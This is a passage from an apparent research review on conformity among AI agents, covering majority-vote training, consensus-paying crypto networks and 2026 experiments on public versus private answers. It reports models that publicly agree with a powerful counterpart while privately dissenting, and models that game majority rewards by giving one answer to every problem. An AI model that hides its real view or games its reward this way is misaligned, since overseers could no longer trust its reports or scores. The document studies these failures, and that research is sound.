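The correlation between two models rose with their average capability. When Ross and colleagues measured capability by users' ratings of chatbots, capability and whether the models shared a provider together explained 48% of the variation between pairs. When they used a test of knowledge and reasoning instead, the figure was 58%. Sharing a provider had no significant effect, so buying models from several companies may not give an operator a varied panel. Averaging any number of the models could not bring the variance of this leftover behavior below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model.

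The finding is suggestive, but its p-values deserve little weight because the 21 pairs reuse the same seven models, so they are not independent. The leftover behavior also isn't necessarily error, since two models that both react sensibly to momentum will be correlated. Every model saw the same scenario, so none had a private signal. Ross and colleagues found that capable models respond similarly to the same public information, whereas Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers privately observe the same thing.

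Blame-sharing depends on whether the evaluator believes that able agents fail together. Kim and colleagues' comparison of wrong answers supports that belief more directly, because more accurate models made more similar errors. An evaluator who knows this has some reason to forgive a model for a mistake that the leading models also made, and to think worse of one that failed alone.

Under an agreement score, correlation instead encourages honesty. Suppose the findings of two code reviewers have a correlation of c, on flawed and sound changes alike. When one finds a flaw, the chance that the other reports it too rises from 0.23 to c + (1 − c) × 0.23, which passes one half when c exceeds about 0.35. Above that level, a reviewer who sees a flaw does best to report it. But this protects only findings that peers would probably make too. A flaw that one reviewer finds in a log file the others lack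 is still unlikely to match anyone's report.

Correlated agents can also earn high agreement scores for a shared mistake. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues showed every trading agent the same commentary, stating that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, prices deviated from true value five to seven times as much as in a market of random traders. With neutral commentary, the same models tracked true value more closely than the random traders did. The experiment did not reward agents for agreeing, and shared misinformation is enough to explain the result.

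### Can an AI agent have a reputation to protect?

Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, argue that agents can have reputations much as workers do. They define reputation as the updated belief about an agent's type, given a history that may include past output, client reviews and benchmark scores. Clients pay more for an agent they believe is able. Their definition is close to the 1990 one, although they mostly discuss labor markets they expect rather than ones they observed.

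Unlike Scharfstein and Stein's managers, Zhang and colleagues' agents can run private experiments on themselves. An agent's view of its own ability, which Zhang and colleagues call "self-esteem," is therefore generally more accurate than its reputation. Managers who know more than the market about their own ability sometimes gain by standing out. If AI agents gain similar knowledge of themselves, career concerns could lead them to dissent needlessly as well as to copy.

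In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that the comparison with people fails from the start. They list eight conditions for a working reputation system, including a persistent identity, past behavior that predicts future behavior, sensitivity to sanctions and a real disadvantage to starting again under a new name. An agent, they say, is assembled from a model, a prompt, tools and a memory, all of which can be replaced. Its operator can switch its persona, its weights do not change in response to what happens in use, and anyone with access can copy or discard it. An agent may therefore keep a good record under the same name after its behavior has changed.

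This is a strong objection to trusting an unfamiliar agent because of its ratings, but a weaker one to the herding model, which needs fewer conditions. Scharfstein and Stein's manager B makes one choice and then faces the market's judgment. B need not meet the same evaluator repeatedly, and other managers need not learn from B's punishment. The model requires only that B's payoff rises with the evaluator's opinion and that B's choice responds to the payoff. With an agreement score, the payoff depends directly on agreement, so the evaluator's opinion isn't needed either.

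When a developer adjusts a model's weights to raise its agreement score, the model can develop a tendency to match others. That tendency persists in every copy of the model, including copies with no record of the grading. The most direct case is training that rewards a model for matching the majority answer. Hu and colleagues' point about fixed weights applies to an agent in use, not to a model in training.

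Selection can produce conformity without changing any agent. An operator who tries twenty combinations of model and prompt and keeps the five that agree most will end up with a conforming panel, even if no member has ever responded to a reward.

Context is the least durable substitute, because the operator can remove it by changing the prompt, whereas a tendency from training stays in the model. A prompt that mentions peers, rankings or a reputation at risk may lead a model to write as a worried employee would, as the Claude Opus agent did in the simulated academic dispute. Rerunning an agent without the mention of evaluation therefore helps to separate the effect of the prompt from that of training.

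### Networks that pay for consensus

Some cryptocurrency networks provide what Hu and colleagues find missing, because their validators have accounts, payment records and money at stake. But these usually belong to a person or a company.

On Bittensor, validators score "miners," who supply AI outputs or other digital services. A miner's consensus score is the highest score that validators with at least half of the total stake met or exceeded. Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The consensus is 0.3, since validators with 60% of the stake gave at least that much. The network cuts the third validator's score to 0.3 when it calculates the miner's pay, and the excess can also reduce that validator's own reward.

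Bittensor's cut to scores is meant to stop a minority of validators from inflating the scores of their own miners, and its guarantees assume that most of the stake is honest. But the cut also applies to a validator who correctly spots an excellent miner before anyone else. The design partly makes up for this by letting a validator's claim on a miner's earnings build up over time, which rewards early backing. That reward is worth most if other validators later agree.

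Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) models validators who can pay to obtain a private signal about the miners. Under simplifying assumptions, a validator earns the most in a single round by reporting the consensus. The paper distinguishes "lazy" copiers, who skip the evaluation, from "active" copiers, who do the evaluation but submit someone else's scores. Only active copying resembles reputational herding, because a lazy copier has no evidence to withhold. Active copying also costs more, so a validator who intends to follow the consensus has little reason to choose it. When validators copy lazily instead, the group loses the private signal because nobody gathers it.

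Copying has been profitable in practice. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that many large copiers waited for validators to publish their scores, then calculated the stake-weighted median and submitted it as their own. They earned more per unit of stake than any single honest validator, who was bound to disagree with the others sometimes. Bittensor now offers a way to hide scores temporarily, but in Opentensor's 2024 simulation of 30 subnets (the network's separate marketplaces), a copier's returns still matched or exceeded the median validator's on 10 of them.

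In these accounts, a validator's operator does the copying with a program that computes a median. This requires neither a language model nor any concern for reputation. Bittensor is good evidence that paying for agreement attracts copying, but it provides little evidence about how AI agents respond to such payments.

GenLayer uses language models as judges. One validator, the leader, proposes a result, and the others run the task independently and submit encrypted votes, so they cannot copy each other's votes but can still try to predict them. According to *Basic Concepts of GenLayer Fee Distribution*, validators in the majority earn a fee, while those in the minority lose part of theirs "as a penalty for being incorrect." The network takes a validator's stake for more serious offenses, such as failing to respond or committing a cryptographic violation. GenLayer's page on these penalties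 lists missed deadlines but does not mention dissent.

Mira, a network that checks AI outputs, rewards accurate verifiers and puts at risk the stake of those who consistently deviate from consensus, according to CoinDesk. A verifier who is right when most others are wrong could therefore lose their stake as well as income.

GenLayer's *Validators and Validator Roles* explains that the operator configures the node's language model, so the operator is again the person who can respond to the payments. The model may vote on the merits without knowing that money is involved. But an operator who wants to be in the majority has a reason to run the model most other operators run, and the panel can become less varied even if no model changes its answer.

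In CoinDesk's *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, Albert Castellana, one of the project's founders, responds to a version of this worry by saying that each query to a model uses a new random seed and so gives a different answer. The article adds that validators would probably need rigorous coordination to arrive at the same wrong answer. Neither reassurance fits the evidence well. Li and Hai gained almost nothing by sampling one model repeatedly, and the models that Kim and colleagues compared often shared wrong answers without coordinating.

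GenLayer gives dissenters a way to profit. A validator can post a bond and appeal to a new, larger panel, and gets back one and a half times the bond if the panel overturns the result. If the appeal fails, the validator loses the whole bond. Leaving other fees aside, an appeal is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two thirds.

Turning to a new panel is reasonable when the first panel was unlucky, but not when the evidence is hard to see. If each of seven new validators had a 30% chance of recognizing a real flaw, as in the code-review case, a majority of at least four would recognize it only 13% of the time. Adding more validators would lower that chance further, because Condorcet's theorem implies that larger groups are less likely to reach the right majority decision when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

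Human voters face the same incentive on Kleros and UMA, two systems for settling disputes. Both rely on the assumption that a voter who wants the largest reward will try to predict how most others will vote (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Kleros argues that the best strategy is therefore to vote for the honest and fair outcome. This works if voters expect each other to be honest and most of them can see what the honest answer is. The code-review example meets only the first condition.

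### Judges graded against a panel

Companies also use language models to grade other models' work, and an operator without an answer key may grade each judge on a panel by how often it agrees with the rest. Suppose the panel's majority is right 84% of the time on yes-or-no verdicts. A new judge that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the majority's, will agree with the majority in about 77% of cases (0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16). A judge that always votes with the majority will score 100%, although it is right only 84% of the time.

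The models tested on Colombian law show the gap between agreement and accuracy, although they were answering questions, not judging. The best model beat the majority vote by 6.2 percentage points, so it must have been right when the majority was wrong on at least 6.2% of the questions. If it had been scored on agreement with the majority, it would have lost points on each of those questions.

A judge on a panel graded by agreement may never see the other judges' answers or its own grade. In that case it isn't copying anyone, and the operator creates the conformity by replacing judges who disagree. If the developer also trains judges on those grades, a judge can learn to give the expected verdict even when it works alone.

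## Training models on the majority's answer

A developer who has questions but no answer key can train a model by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. A *majority reward* goes to answers that match the most common answer among several samples or agents, whether or not that answer is correct.

The "peers" in most of these methods are samples from a single model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can attempt the same problem 32 times and reach several different answers. The model makes each attempt without access to the others, so it can't copy an earlier answer.

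### How votes change a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, often against an answer key, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with a vote because they wanted a method that could work even on problems people can't solve. Their program takes 16 mathematics problems at a time and has the model write 32 solutions to each. It treats the most common final answer as correct, scores every solution that reaches it 1 and the rest 0, and updates the weights. The updated model's answers then determine the vote on the next batch.

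Suppose a problem has two possible answers, the model picks the right one 40% of the time, and training rewards each of three samples for matching the majority. The majority is right with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352, so it is less reliable than a single sample. If all three samples agree, they earn the same reward and training favors none of them, so only split votes matter. Two wrong answers outvote a right one 43.2% of the time, and training then makes the right answer less likely. Two right answers outvote a wrong one only 28.8% of the time, so the right answer becomes less likely on balance. Training with an answer key would favor the right answer in both cases. If the model starts at 60%, the two percentages swap and voting helps.

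The effect compounds over repeated rounds of training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most that one round can raise the majority answer's probability. If that answer has probability p, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model, its probability can rise to pe^(1/β)/(pe^(1/β) + 1 − p). With β = 1 and a wrong answer that starts at 60%, three rounds at this maximum raise it to 80%, 92% and 97%, while the right answer falls from 40% to 3%. Real updates are much smaller, but the paper proves that if the majority answer stays the same and keeps gaining probability, the model converges on the answer it favored at the start.

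With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any wrong one. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the vote picks a wrong answer when the right one is the most likely: (K − 1)exp(−GΔ²/2), where K is the number of possible answers, G is the number of samples and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the most likely wrong one. With two answers, a 75% chance of the right one and 32 samples, the limit is below 2%. But extra samples help only if the right answer is the most likely. In the 40% example, raising the number of samples from 3 to 31 lowers the chance of a right vote from 35.2% to 12.8%.

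*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority is wrong much more often on harder problems, so training on its answer is riskiest there.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. With each set, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. With two of the sets, it essentially matched a copy trained on the true answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it matched the copy only at first. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, at 75% of what the copy eventually reached, and then fell.

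The model's reward jumped just as its accuracy collapsed. It was now writing essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This strategy is ideal under a majority reward because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, when rewarded for matching the majority's answer, came to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

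He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They varied the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for drifting, using five rewards based on how much a model's answers agreed or how confident it was. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data. The starting model also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 updates, while a small Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions kept its rewards more than 80% accurate throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from training on true answers. The models in these experiments have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is uncertain how long a much larger one would last.

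Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for 600 updates when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that with few problems, the model memorizes an answer to each instead of changing how it answers in general. It can also memorize wrong answers. When they chose 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong, the majority's answer never matched the correct one after the first 100 updates, but the model still improved on other competition problems.

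### Why wrong votes sometimes do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how a model can improve despite wrong votes. Each update combines lessons from many problems, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. If wrong votes push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while the useful lessons add up. On five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers, within measurement error.

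The mistakes cancel out only if they are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 30% of the true grades at random, the update kept its direction. When they reversed about 20% by a single rule, marking the longest right solutions wrong and the shortest wrong ones right, its alignment with the true update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. With 31% reversed this way, the alignment was negative.

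Wrong answers to mathematics problems can be almost any number, so they need not match. Wrong votes are likely to do more harm in code review, because if reviewers miss most flaws, nearly every wrong vote is an acceptance, and nearly all the mistakes push the model toward accepting. Wilson and colleagues, who worked on mathematics, expect majority rewards to do worst where many problems share a misconception.

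Even in mathematics, training on majority votes did not fully match training on true answers. After 20 updates, rewarding agreement with the majority had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-try accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for rewarding true answers. But the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 samples rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. The majority reward mostly made the model give its most common answers more reliably, and did much less to correct them. Still, of 66 hard test problems on which the original majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training. The proof by He and colleagues considers each problem separately, so it doesn't cover this kind of improvement.

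### Rewarding the winning side of a debate

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment. Three copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's reasoning and answer again. The model is then trained to prefer the reasoning behind the majority's final answer over any dissenting reasoning, without any check of which is right.

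Samanta and colleagues compared four ways to train on these labels. One trains the model to imitate the majority's reasoning, and another rewards new samples that reach the debate's answer. The other two train the model to favor the majority's reasoning over the dissenting reasoning, and these usually worked best.

Training raised Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 32.8% to 59.7% in debate and from 22.9% to 46.0% when it worked alone. The debate's labels were about as useful as true answers. With the reward-based method, Llama-8B scored 44.8% in debate on MATH after training on debate labels and 48.6% after training on true answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the scores were 84.2% and 83.2%. Training on debate also appears to help more than training on a simple vote. With similar preference training, labels from a simple vote raised Llama-8B's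 solo accuracy on GSM8K by 12.9 points, while debate labels together with the peers' reasoning raised it by 18.2.

Some of the improvement comes from learning to finish an answer. The models had only 256 tokens, or about 200 words, per response, and the share of Qwen-2B's responses on GSM8K with no readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, Qwen-2B improved from 0.5% to 16.8%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, and the original one must mostly reflect missing or unreadable answers. Samanta and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the gains to better reasoning, and found that improvements persisted without the length limit.

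The labels are also less meaningful when the agents don't agree. In 45.6% of Qwen-2B's debates on GSM8K before training, no two agents reached the same answer, so the "majority" answer was picked at random from theirs.

These averages don't isolate the case in which one agent is right and the other two share a wrong answer. If the lone agent keeps its answer, its correct reasoning becomes an example of what to avoid, and if it switches, the correct answer disappears from the final round. Average accuracy can still rise, for example if training teaches a model to solve 30 more problems in every 100 but makes it abandon the right answer on 10 that only one agent had solved.

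The share of MATH problems that at least one of 20 samples solved rose by as much as 22.4 percentage points. If training had mainly erased correct minority answers, that share should have fallen. But it would also rise if the model finished more of its answers, so we can't tell from this result what happened to correct minority answers. Samanta and colleagues list amplified bias as a possible limitation and suggest that future work make better use of minority reasoning.

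### Keeping minority answers alive

There is more direct evidence that a simple majority reward can eliminate correct minority answers. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school contest, without giving them the answers. They measured how often each model solved those problems in one try, and at least once in 16 tries. EVOL-RL is their method.

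| Model | Tries | Before training | Majority reward | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 16 | 32.4% | 16.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 12.0% | 20.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16 | 39.4% | 20.0% | 38.1% |

After training with a majority reward, both models did better on a single try, but they solved no more problems in 16 tries than in one. Each model now solved a given problem either every time or never, and it could no longer solve about half of the problems it had sometimes solved before.

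EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but protects variety in how a model reasons by adding a bonus for unusual reasoning. A program compares the meaning of the solutions and gives a higher score to those that differ most from the rest. Solutions that reach the majority answer earn between 0.5 and 1, and the others earn between −1 and −0.5, so a solution that disagrees with the majority always scores below one that agrees, however original its reasoning is.

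EVOL-RL also makes two other changes that encourage exploration, so the novelty bonus is only part of why it works. One is an incentive for less predictable wording. Removing it lowered the smaller model's 16-try score from 40.9% to 31.4%, while removing the novelty bonus lowered it to 35.6%.

If 16 samples split 8, 5 and 3 among three answers, an ordinary majority reward treats only the answer with 8 votes as correct. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) treats each answer as correct in turn and combines the results, giving more weight to answers with more votes. If no answer gets at least three votes, it penalizes all 16 solutions. It also gives less weight to problems on which the original model was inconsistent.

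Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six tests after training with RESTRAIN, compared with 42.2% after training with a majority reward and 51.4% with true answers. RESTRAIN nearly matched true answers overall because it did better in science. On the four mathematics tests alone, it averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for true answers. Without the weighting of all answers, RESTRAIN's average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the original model's 38.0%. But votes still determine the weights, so a correct answer that appears in only one sample has little influence.

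*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second vote after making the model less likely to give its usual answers. It briefly trains a temporary copy of the model to avoid its most confident word choices, then samples from that copy. The winner is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. This mean is low if either share is low. For example, a wrong answer with 60% of the first vote and 10% of the second scores 0.17 and loses to a right answer with 30% and 40%, which scores 0.34.

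On eight tests, Dual Consensus beat a majority reward by an average of 3.6 points with Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, 1.0 with Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.7 with Qwen3-8B-Base. The second vote may not be the main reason for these gains, because the largest model's average on five tests fell by only 0.3 points when Du and colleagues returned to a simple vote and kept the rest of the method. They acknowledge that the method corrects little when both votes favor the same wrong answer.

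*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving no positive reward unless one answer has a clear lead. This keeps the model from learning from weak majorities, but an answer with a clear lead can still be wrong.

Simpler precautions can also delay or prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the model's peak performance by checking it against true answers to 1% of the problems. Taking every vote from the original model also made training more stable, because the model being trained could no longer influence its own labels. A different reward brought more lasting success in a study by He and colleagues, in which a model checked whether its arithmetic reached a target number. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one that works, and the reward doesn't depend on how many samples agree.

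### Popular answers and visible peers

Rewarding a model for giving the majority's answer makes it more likely to give its popular answers even when it works alone. A model that copied its peers to look competent would change its answer depending on whether it could see or predict theirs. Shafayat and colleagues' results show only the first tendency, since their samples never saw one another. The effect is closer to *internalization*, in which the private and public answers both move to the majority's, except that here the majority consists of the model's own samples.

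Training a model to agree with itself could make it less likely to defer to others, because a model that gives the same answer every time may be harder for its peers to persuade. Debate training is more likely to encourage deference, since the agents read each other's reasoning before they give the answers that determine the labels. They might learn to judge that reasoning, or just to join whichever side has more support.

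Some of Samanta and colleagues' results fit the more favorable explanation. Before training, debate made Llama-3B less accurate on MathQA, another set of word problems, and training reduced this loss. For Llama-8B on GSM8K, including the peers' reasoning in training raised individual accuracy after debate from 78.0% to 81.2%. But following the majority would also improve accuracy in a group whose majority is usually right.

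Samanta and colleagues' main results are accuracy and agreement rates, which cannot distinguish between the two explanations. That requires a test in which the majority is wrong. A researcher could train one copy of a model on debate majorities and another on true answers, until both were equally accurate when answering alone. Both copies would then answer questions they usually get right, first alone and then after seeing two peers give the same wrong answer. If the copy trained on majorities switched to the wrong answer more often, its training would have made it more deferential.

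## What agents say when agreement is rewarded or disagreement is costly

Researchers in 2026 tested whether agents that join a wrong majority trust their peers or are protecting their reputations. They changed the consequences of disagreeing while keeping the evidence the same, or asked for a private answer as well as a public one. None of their experiments puts an agent in the position of Scharfstein and Stein's manager B, who has a private signal and faces an evaluator who will learn the truth.

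### A counterpart with power over one's career

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues had two copies of a model discuss a yes-or-no decision for five rounds. At each turn, an agent first answered off the record, having been promised that the other agent would never see its answer. It then made a public statement, which was added to the shared conversation. Both responses began with a decision label, so a program could compare them directly.

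In each of the three scenarios, one agent had a reason to disagree with a more powerful counterpart. An early-career researcher sees the advantages of submitting a paper now, while a senior coauthor wants more experiments. A mid-level manager doubts a candidate for promotion whom a senior leader is sponsoring. The policy director of an environmental group has reservations about a climate bill that the chair of its coalition wants to endorse. The agents were not told to agree, persuade or win.

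The baseline condition included only these roles. Two other conditions made agreement advantageous for the junior agent, one through past events and the other through future ones. For example, in the past version of the promotion scenario, the senior leader had once secured the manager's promotion. In the future version of the manuscript scenario, the senior coauthor disliked rushed publications and would soon lead the committee deciding on the researcher's tenure. The last two conditions gave the junior agent a past experience or a future prospect that supported its own view, such as having once lost a discovery to a rival by waiting too long.

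Ten models ran each setup five times, for a total of 750 runs. The junior agent's public and private decisions differed in 2.8% of turns at baseline, 0.5% when the added context supported its own view, and 39.9% when agreement was advantageous. The senior agent's hardly ever did. Every condition used the same promise of confidentiality, so the promise alone can't explain the increase.

The models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave different public and private decisions in 9.3% of turns in both the past and the future version, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 92.0% of turns in the past version and 90.7% in the future version. An agent whose public and private decisions rarely differ may still have given up its view, as the results for the future version show.

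| Model | Publicly agrees with counterpart | Privately agrees with counterpart | Public and private decisions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

At baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 publicly agreed with its counterpart in 1.3% of turns. The prospect of being judged raised this to 36.0%, and its private answer usually changed too, which is *internalization*. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave way publicly, it mostly kept its private answer, which is *withholding*.

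DeepSeek V3.2's percentages imply that in 14 of the 16 turns where its public and private answers differed, it sided with the counterpart in private and against it in public. In one off-the-record answer, it gave the senior coauthor's influence over tenure as a reason for its "actual view" that the team should wait. A stake can therefore change the private answer too, so that answer isn't a reliable record of what the agent would have said without the stake.

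In some private answers, agents cited the pressure directly. A Qwen 3.5 agent in the researcher's role wrote that it had "conceded publicly to protect my tenure prospects." Others mentioned coalition funding or loyalty to a sponsor. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat these answers only as what a model writes for a different audience, not as its true beliefs. Many runs contained no such admission. The setup also comes close to asking for a confession, since it describes the agent's worries about tenure and then asks the agent to speak confidentially.

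The tenure condition resembles a career concern, except that the evaluator, the senior coauthor, has a favorite choice and makes it known. The junior agent is therefore telling a superior what the superior wants to hear. In the 1990 model, the market has no favorite, and B copies A because agreement is a sign of ability. The tenure condition also has no peer score, and no later outcome reveals who was right. Both coauthors work from the same facts, so the junior one has an assigned leaning but no private signal.

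One of the conditions meant to support the agent's own view comes slightly closer to the original herding model. In the future version of the promotion scenario, the manager reads that people who back a candidate who later struggles may face criticism for poor judgment, and that opposing the sponsor could affect how leaders see the manager. The climate scenario has similar warnings. Reputation is at risk either way, and the outcome will eventually be known. Across the three scenarios in this condition, no model publicly agreed with its counterpart in more than 4.0% of turns. Mentioning a risk of dissenting was therefore not enough to produce conformity when the agent also had a reason to fear being wrong. However, the prompt did not suggest that people who were wrong together would be forgiven, which is what makes copying attractive in the original herding model.

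### Changing only the evaluation

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) more cleanly isolated the effect of being evaluated, using a much more trivial decision. A model takes part in a meeting of 20 that must choose whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt assigns it a private preference for one fruit and states that the colleagues it has asked prefer the other. The model then votes. Bito and colleagues varied the social setting, for example by stating that the vote would or would not affect a later performance evaluation, and sampled 120 votes for each version.

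Five of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the vote affected the evaluation. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to having its name on the ballot but reacted strongly to the evaluation. The colleagues' opinions were the same in both cases, so statistical herding can't explain the difference. But neither fruit is the right answer and nobody has evidence, so going along doesn't harm the group.

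In the same experiment, five of the six models also conformed more when the colleagues had seen the room and knew its wall color and lighting. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model it tested, and more of it in a setting designed to capture learning from others than in one designed to capture social pressure. An agent that yields to a group may therefore be learning from the others, responding to social pressure, or both.

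Bito and colleagues assigned agents a private view in the prompt, which makes the results harder to interpret. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) went further, giving 16 of 20 agents both private objections to policies such as a full return to the office and a wish to fit in. When the agents discussed these policies, 64% to 94% of the objectors conformed in public, depending on the model. The range was still 52% to 92% when the prompts left out the wish to fit in and the statement that others seemed to agree.

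YS concludes that conformity arises from the interaction itself, because it persists without those instructions. But the agent's objection also comes from its prompt. An agent that objects in private may only be repeating that part of the prompt, and if it omits the objection in public, it may be giving more weight to another part or to the conversation. YS also counted neutral statements as conformity.

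YS's scenarios had five levels of authority behind the policy, from a few people mentioning it casually to an order from the top. Average conformity was between 80% and 88% at every level, and it was highest at the weakest one. Agents that were weighing the consequences of dissent should conform more readily to a chief executive's order than to a passing remark. These agents seem to have responded to the presence of a norm, regardless of the consequences of breaking it.

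### Paying for unanimity

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) studies a game that rewards agreement directly. In it, 36 copies of a model form a network and choose red or blue in each of up to 50 rounds, seeing only their neighbors' choices. In most games, half the copies prefer each color. If all 36 choose the same color, those who prefer it earn £0.20 each and the others earn £0.15. Otherwise nobody earns anything. Holding out for the preferred color therefore pays only if it is at least three-quarters as likely to produce unanimity on that color as switching is to produce unanimity on the other.

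Six open models reached unanimity in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%), while ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180 (71%). The gap is wider in the six settings that both played, where the open models succeeded in 2 of 1,080 games. Most of the open models' successes came when every message reached the whole network, a setting in which Jones and colleagues did not test ChatGPT. People playing similar games have succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the setting.

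ChatGPT did well because it closely followed the majority of its neighbors and rarely insisted on its own color. It also passed on information about parts of the network that its neighbors couldn't see. But when the network consisted of nine tight groups of four and the agents could not send messages, ChatGPT failed in all 30 games, probably because following neighbors led different groups to settle on different colors.

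Giving way in this game is sensible and harmless, because neither color is correct and no agent has information that would help the group choose. Jones and colleagues also kept the payments the same in every game, so we can't tell how much of the agreement they caused. A test of reputational herding, or of an agreement score, would give each agent a hint about which color was correct and still pay for unanimity. If ChatGPT gave up its hint as readily as its preferred color, the 36 agents would be paid for agreeing even though they had ignored most of their evidence.

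### Has an agent that yields changed its mind?

Comparing an agent's answers before and after it hears from its peers can't show whether it was persuaded or is hiding its view. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' decisions in isolation, then showed them ambiguous comments from colleagues and asked for a public decision. Accuracy fell by as much as 47.8 percentage points. A second private answer, after the comments, would help to show whether agents that were right alone and wrong in public had changed their minds.

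The agent writes even a private answer for a reader. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked instead at activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to each word. They first tried to read the agent's own answer, a multiple-choice letter, from its activations. To test the method, they had a coordinator tell the agent which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. The method did not rank the agent's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases, so it could not detect a disagreement that Ni and Zou knew was there.

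One experiment looks for a fact that leads to the answer but that nobody states. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The agent first answers alone. Three scripted peers then all say Rome, and the agent answers again. The word "Spain" never appears in the conversation. If Spain is still detectable in the activations as the agent begins to write "Rome," the model has worked out the premise for Madrid while giving a different answer.

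A language model passes a long list of numbers through dozens of layers, and the last layer turns it into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model could write next. Ni and Zou used a method called the Jacobian lens to see which tokens an earlier layer is leading toward. It multiplies the numbers h_ℓ at layer ℓ by J_ℓ = E[∂h_L/∂h_ℓ], the average effect of a small change at that layer on the last layer, L, and then converts the result into token scores. They measured how often the unstated fact ranked among the top 100 of at least 128,000 tokens, and subtracted the same rate for an unrelated fact. A reading of zero means the fact was no easier to detect than the unrelated one.

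The table shows how often agents gave in to three peers, and the reading for the agents that gave in. The last two columns show results when the agents could no longer see their own earlier answer.

| Model | Gave in | Reading | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Reading, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
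| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented the premise of their original answer, and in all four they did so when that answer was hidden. So even while stating an answer that contradicted the premise, the agents could work it out again from the question and were not just rereading what they had written.

Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters but caution that a represented premise is not a belief. A model may infer "Spain" automatically whenever it reads about the Sagrada Familia, whatever answer it then gives. The agents that conformed also represented the unstated fact behind their peers' answer, with readings between 0.16 and 0.40 in the two Qwen models and Gemma. On average, then, their activations represented the facts behind both answers.

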